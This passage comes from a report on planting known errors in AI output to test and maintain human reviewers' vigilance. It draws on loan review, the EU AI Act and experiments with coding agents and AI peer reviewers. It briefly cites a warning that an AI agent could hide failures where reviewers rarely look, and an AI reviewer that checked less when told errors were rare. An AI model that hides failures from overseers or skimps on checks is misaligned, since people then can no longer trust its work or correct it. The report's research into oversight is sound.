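Planted errors can also get into training data. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers may use reviewers' approvals to train AI systems. If an officer approves the altered summary and the bank's software stores it as a good example, the AI system may learn to overstate incomes. If the officer rejects it, the bank's accuracy statistics will include an error that the AI system never made. The bank therefore has to keep test files, and officers' responses to them, out of its training data and accuracy statistics.

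An X-ray screener learns within seconds that a threat image was planted, but a loan officer may spend an hour on a file and phone the applicant's employer before learning that it contains a planted error. The bank should disclose the test as soon as the officer reports the error or signs off the file. Until then, any enquiry about the file should go to the people who run the tests. Scoring is also harder than when a screener presses a "threat" button, because an officer who writes "income seems high" may have found the error or only guessed. The bank can ask officers to mark the wrong statement and name the document that contradicts it.

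If the file belongs to a real applicant, the officer must then review the correct summary, just as a screener checks the bag again. A planted flaw is harder to undo once it is in shared code. Other developers may have changed the lines around it, and restoring the old version would erase their work. Someone has to remove only the planted lines and rerun the automatic tests.

Finally, the bank records the kind of error, the officer's response, the time spent and any other errors the officer found. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, because high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. One miss is weak evidence about an officer, but a poor record over many tests warrants a response. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from the rules for US nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status.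 Those who fall short complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. Reviewers could likewise do a minimum amount of checking without AI, take regular tests and work under supervision if they fall below the minimum.

### How AI output differs from X-ray images

An airport can build its image library from a list of weapons and bombs, but nobody can list every way a loan summary or a computer program might be wrong. Officers may improve only at finding the kinds of error the bank plants, as the students who searched for letters did. To test this, the bank can plant wrong figures and missing facts for a year and then add invented support. The first results on the new kind of error will show whether officers have become more careful in general.

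People also disagree about what counts as an error. TechDispatch describes a study of hiring and lending that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,400 professionals. They were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a bank plants a discriminatory recommendation and a loan officer approves it, the officer may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it. In that case, it would be wrong to record a lapse of attention, and more tests would not solve the problem. A bank can avoid disputes by planting only errors that two experts independently recognise, but then it learns nothing about officers' judgement in contested cases.

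When each review takes a long time, reviewers see few tests. An officer who handles six files a day, 2 percent of them tests, gets one test about every eight working days and needs more than three years to complete 100. The airport screeners that Buser and colleagues studied got about 13 a week. Raising the share to 10 percent would cut the time needed for 100 tests to about eight months, but a tenth of the officer's files would then serve no customer.

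Natural errors may also change faster than the bank can update its tests. A new version of an AI system may stop getting incomes wrong and start misreading employment contracts. Some errors may even be deliberate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an AI agent able to predict what a person is unlikely to inspect could hide its failures there. Catching careless mistakes doesn't show that a reviewer can catch sabotage, so testers also need to imitate such an agent by studying the reviewer's habits and trying hard to get a flaw past them.

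### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, including those for credit assessment, so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on the system too much. When a system identifies people remotely by biometric features such as their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

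Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how to maintain that competence when AI does the routine work. Neither article requires employers to plant errors or to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since a warning alone did little for the students in the Berlin spacecraft experiment.

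Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for systems such as credit assessment, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027. Other uses with that date include employment, education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus cites late technical standards as one reason for the changes. It also softened the duty to teach staff about AI, and employers no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge.

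A system already in use on the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that installs a credit-assessment system in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 for as long as it keeps the system without significantly changing its design.

Even where rules on human oversight of AI apply, regulators will struggle to tell whether a company is following them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have heard about automation bias, but not that anyone catches errors. The other approach is to watch people oversee the system for a set period and count the errors they find and the bad decisions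 they override. This requires experts in psychological research, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat such a test, or whether a software update or a change of staff should prompt a new one.

Langer and colleagues add that some requirements have no agreed right answer, because fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Without concrete standards, a company could later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible.

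Planted errors could make the second approach cheaper, since reviewers would take the test during their normal work. But Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so a bank whose officers catch 60 percent of planted errors can't tell whether it complies. The amended Act calls for Commission guidelines on applying Article 14, and the guidelines could set a minimum or at least require companies to report their detection rate.

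### Objections and replies

Human review may already use up much of the time the AI system saves, and planted errors add to that work. Suppose officers review 1,000 ordinary files at 30 minutes each, or 500 hours. Twenty test files add 10 hours of review and, at an hour each, 20 hours of preparation, so the workload rises by 6 percent. Reusing a file with several officers reduces the preparation, but officers who talk to each other may recognise it. If the tests also make officers spend 30 minutes on files they used to approve in two, review will take much longer, but the extra time will go to checks that the bank had been relying on and nobody was doing.

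Reviewers may object to being watched. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results in performance evaluations. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Coney's anonymous team results avoid singling anyone out, but an employer can't offer a break or retraining to someone it can't identify. One compromise is to show individual results only to the reviewer and the person who runs the tests, and give managers the team's totals. TechDispatch recommends looking for causes in the system before blaming the operator. If every officer misses the second loan, the software may make the credit report hard to find.

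A good score can also reassure a company when it shouldn't, because officers who catch 95 percent of planted errors may still miss errors nobody thought to plant. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests plausibly overstate real detection. TechDispatch warns more generally that human oversight can create a false sense of security and make a defective system seem acceptable. Planted errors can still expose oversight that doesn't work, because officers who miss half of the obvious ones are very unlikely to catch subtle natural errors.

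A company can look for those errors by auditing work that reviewers have approved, as Coney also recommends. If an expert rechecks 500 approved loan files and finds natural errors in ten, about 2 percent of approved files contain an error the expert can find, regardless of how many planted errors the officers caught.

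## What experiments with planted AI errors have found

Researchers have often planted errors in AI output, but almost always to measure how many of them people catch. To learn whether planted errors keep reviewers alert, researchers would have to plant them in some people's work and not in others', then compare how many other errors each group catches. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison with people who review AI output, although several organisations recommend planting errors. Two of the studies that measured how many errors people catch come close, because they also recorded how people worked after an AI system had made mistakes.

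### Wrong figures from company reports

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions and judged whether the figure suggested for each table was right. The researchers prepared the suggestions themselves, so they controlled every error. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

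People judged about two-thirds of the seven suggestions correctly, compared with the 57 percent they would have scored by rejecting them all. They caught 82 percent of garbled figures, such as those with swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31 percent of figures that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though every screen displayed the rules. An employer who planted only swapped digits would therefore rate its reviewers much higher than one who planted figures that broke the rules.

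Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth, but the bonus had no consistent effect. Money can't help people apply a rule they don't understand. The offer was also small, worth 7.5 pence to an average participant on top of £1.95 for the whole task, so the result is weak evidence about larger payments tied to each planted error.

Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. An employer who asks reviewers to document every error, perhaps to make the tests easier to score, may therefore receive fewer reports.

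People who had expressed doubts about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. Suspicion helped in this task because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. If only one in 100 had been wrong, suspicion would have produced mostly false alarms.

The experiment also includes the closest thing to a randomised test of planting errors. The first three suggestions were all wrong for half the participants and all correct for the rest. This made no difference to how many errors people caught in the other seven tables. But Beck and colleagues don't mention telling participants about the early errors, and the task took only about nine minutes. The people who began with three correct figures also saw plenty of wrong ones soon afterwards, so they had little time to become complacent.

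### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python programs with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, one that the check did not catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

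The experiment produced usable results for 71 silent defects:

| What the participant did | Defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and overlooked it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most people who missed a defect had checked something. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero. A planted error that only prompts people to check more may not help if they don't know what to check.

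Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. Confidence also didn't reliably indicate accuracy in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). A new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had performed. Participants then fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. They did extra checks about as often as before but recognised the defect more often. One participant, surprised by a failure, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly. This suggests that feedback may help, but every participant received it, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

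The failed checks suggest that a disclosed error may keep people careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 defects came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the effect lasted for only one item, occasional tests would achieve little. With tests in 2 percent of the work, only about one ordinary item in 50 would directly follow a test, and overall detection would rise from 9 to about 10 percent.

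Reichenbach and colleagues found a much longer effect in Berlin, where students who saw an early failure checked more data for a whole two-hour session. No participant in either experiment knew that the failures were staged. Reviewers who know that any item could be a test may stay careful for longer.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested students by planting wrong suggestions in a tool that proposes one line of code at a time. For example, a student who needed a counter to go up might see a line that made it go down. Accepting a planted error counted as failing the test. Among 55 students, those who accepted suggestions most readily also accepted the most planted errors (a correlation of 0.73). This correlation is partly automatic, because students who accept every suggestion also accept the planted errors, and students can pass by ignoring all suggestions.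 Failing had little connection with how well the finished program worked (a correlation of −0.17). Students could correct a bad line after accepting it, so a failed test did not necessarily lead to a faulty program.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Dissanayake's participants spent longer on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of that time presumably went into the repair. In the emissions experiment, total time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated. Short reviews may justify a closer look, but tracking review time can't replace counting the errors people miss.

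### Harsh grades from an AI system

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people correct an error less readily when they think an AI system made it. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. About half read that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest read that an AI system had. Some saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. A list marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting.

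A teacher who left the harsh grade of 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair grade. Teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade when the harsh grade was labeled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points when it was labeled as an AI system's. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that this gap was 22 percent wider with the AI label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages differ by 14 percent. With lenient grades, the label made no significant difference.

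The label explains only a small part of the problem, because teachers left large errors in place even when they thought a colleague had made them. The university emphasises that younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to harsh AI grades, but according to the article, the differences between some of these groups are uncertain.

An employer should plant errors in both directions. For example, a loan summary that overstates an applicant's income tests whether officers stop bad loans, while one that understates it tests whether they avoid wrongly refusing a good applicant. The teachers' results suggest that people may be less ready to question a strict AI than a lenient one. But each teacher judged only one exercise, so the experiment can't show whether repeated tests would change this tendency.

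### Fatigue from approving agents' actions

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. People who answer many such requests may start approving them without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. The evidence for it is mostly indirect.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents, with a median of 17 reviews each. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the rate at which they asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. The reviewers may have relaxed, or the agents' code may have improved. Planted errors could help separate these explanations, because reviewers would miss more of them if they had relaxed but not if the code had simply improved.

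Other users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, in some cases to avoid hundreds of permission requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These counts cover only reported incidents, so they don't measure how common either problem is among users.

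Experiments with people have been too short to fill the gap. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's actions, but each made only 12 decisions.

The most precise figures on fatigue come from a simulation. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that:

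chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never less than 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer's detection rate falls to 20 percent by the 65th review. If this reviewer checks every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42 percent if it checks only the riskiest 64 percent of actions, because it is less tired. The loss of two percentage points per review does not come from measurements of people, and the reviewers whose agreement Turan measured were also AI models, playing different roles. Turan states these limits and calls for a study with people.

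### Planted errors as tests for AI reviewers

Developers also use planted errors to compare AI systems that review documents. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and tested 12 systems. The best caught 71 percent of the errors in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Every system missed the other seven, which Litvak had made by deleting necessary information. Nobody knows how closely these planted errors resemble the natural ones in scientific papers.

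An AI reviewer can also check less when told that errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI model check short financial briefs written by another against the companies' filings. Nine look-ups were enough to check everything in a brief, and 30 percent of the briefs contained a planted error. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it let no errors through. When told the rate was 3 percent, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer look-ups on average and let a wrong figure through in 9 of 40 briefs.

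The instructions explain much of this. They counted a look-up as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so a full check counted as 27 minutes. At an error rate of 3 percent, skipping it would lose an average of only 18 minutes. Given what it had been led to believe, the AI reviewer chose the option that would lose less time. People at work usually have to guess the error rate from their own experience, and they also get tired and bored. They too may check less when they expect fewer errors, but Lijo's experiment can't show by how much, or whether planted errors would restore their checking.

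### The missing experiment

Suppose a bank wants to know whether planted errors help its loan officers catch an AI system's natural errors. It could assign officers at random to four groups and tell each officer which group they were in:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | Ordinary work | Results for 24 ordinary files chosen at random |
| Planted errors | 24 planted errors, disclosed when the experiment ends | 24 planted errors, each disclosed after the officer's decision |

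Comparing the four groups would show what planting errors and giving feedback each contribute, including the effect of feedback alone, which Wilkinson did not test. Feedback given only on ordinary files could increase misses, as it did in experiments with rare targets.

Each officer would review 240 ordinary files and 24 extra ones, nearly nine weeks' work at six files a day. In two groups, the extra files would contain the planted errors, and in the other groups they would contain no errors. The bank would compare the groups only on natural errors in the ordinary files, false alarms, and time spent. If 5 percent of the ordinary files had a natural error, each officer would see about 12.

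To have an 80 percent chance of confirming a rise in detection from 60 to 70 percent, the bank would need about 356 natural errors in each group if the results were independent. But results for the same officer are correlated, because a careful officer tends to catch more errors of every kind. If that correlation were 0.1, the bank would need 1 + 11 × 0.1, or 2.1, times as many errors. Each group would then need about 750 errors and 63 officers, for a total of 252 officers.

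Experts would have to find the natural errors in the AI system's original summaries, because the approved files would contain only the errors that reviewers missed. To limit this work, the bank could draw everyone's ordinary files from a shared pool of 2,400 closed cases, which would contain about 120 different natural errors. That variety matters because Dissanayake's participants fixed 8 percent of the silent defects in one task and 75 percent in another. However, closed cases are less realistic than live ones.

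*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows that researchers can score people on natural errors when they know the right answers. It used 122 questions on which an AI model was unsure, 76 of which the model got wrong. Seeing the model's two most likely answers did not meaningfully help people on those 76. Lijo had no natural errors to score people on, because the AI system that drafted the briefs made none in 140 of them. The bank should therefore measure its AI system's error rate before recruiting anyone. If only 1 percent of files had a natural error, the experiment would need about 680 officers.

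The planted errors need checking too. *EduPanel* (2026) altered 26 AI scores of teaching videos, then screened them to make sure that the videos could prove them wrong before 12 experts reviewed them. The bank should also leave some kinds of error out of its tests, to see whether officers get better at catching those as well.

Comparing results from the first and last weeks would show whether the effect faded as officers got used to the tests. The bank could then stop planting errors and keep scoring natural ones for another month to see whether the benefit lasts without the tests.
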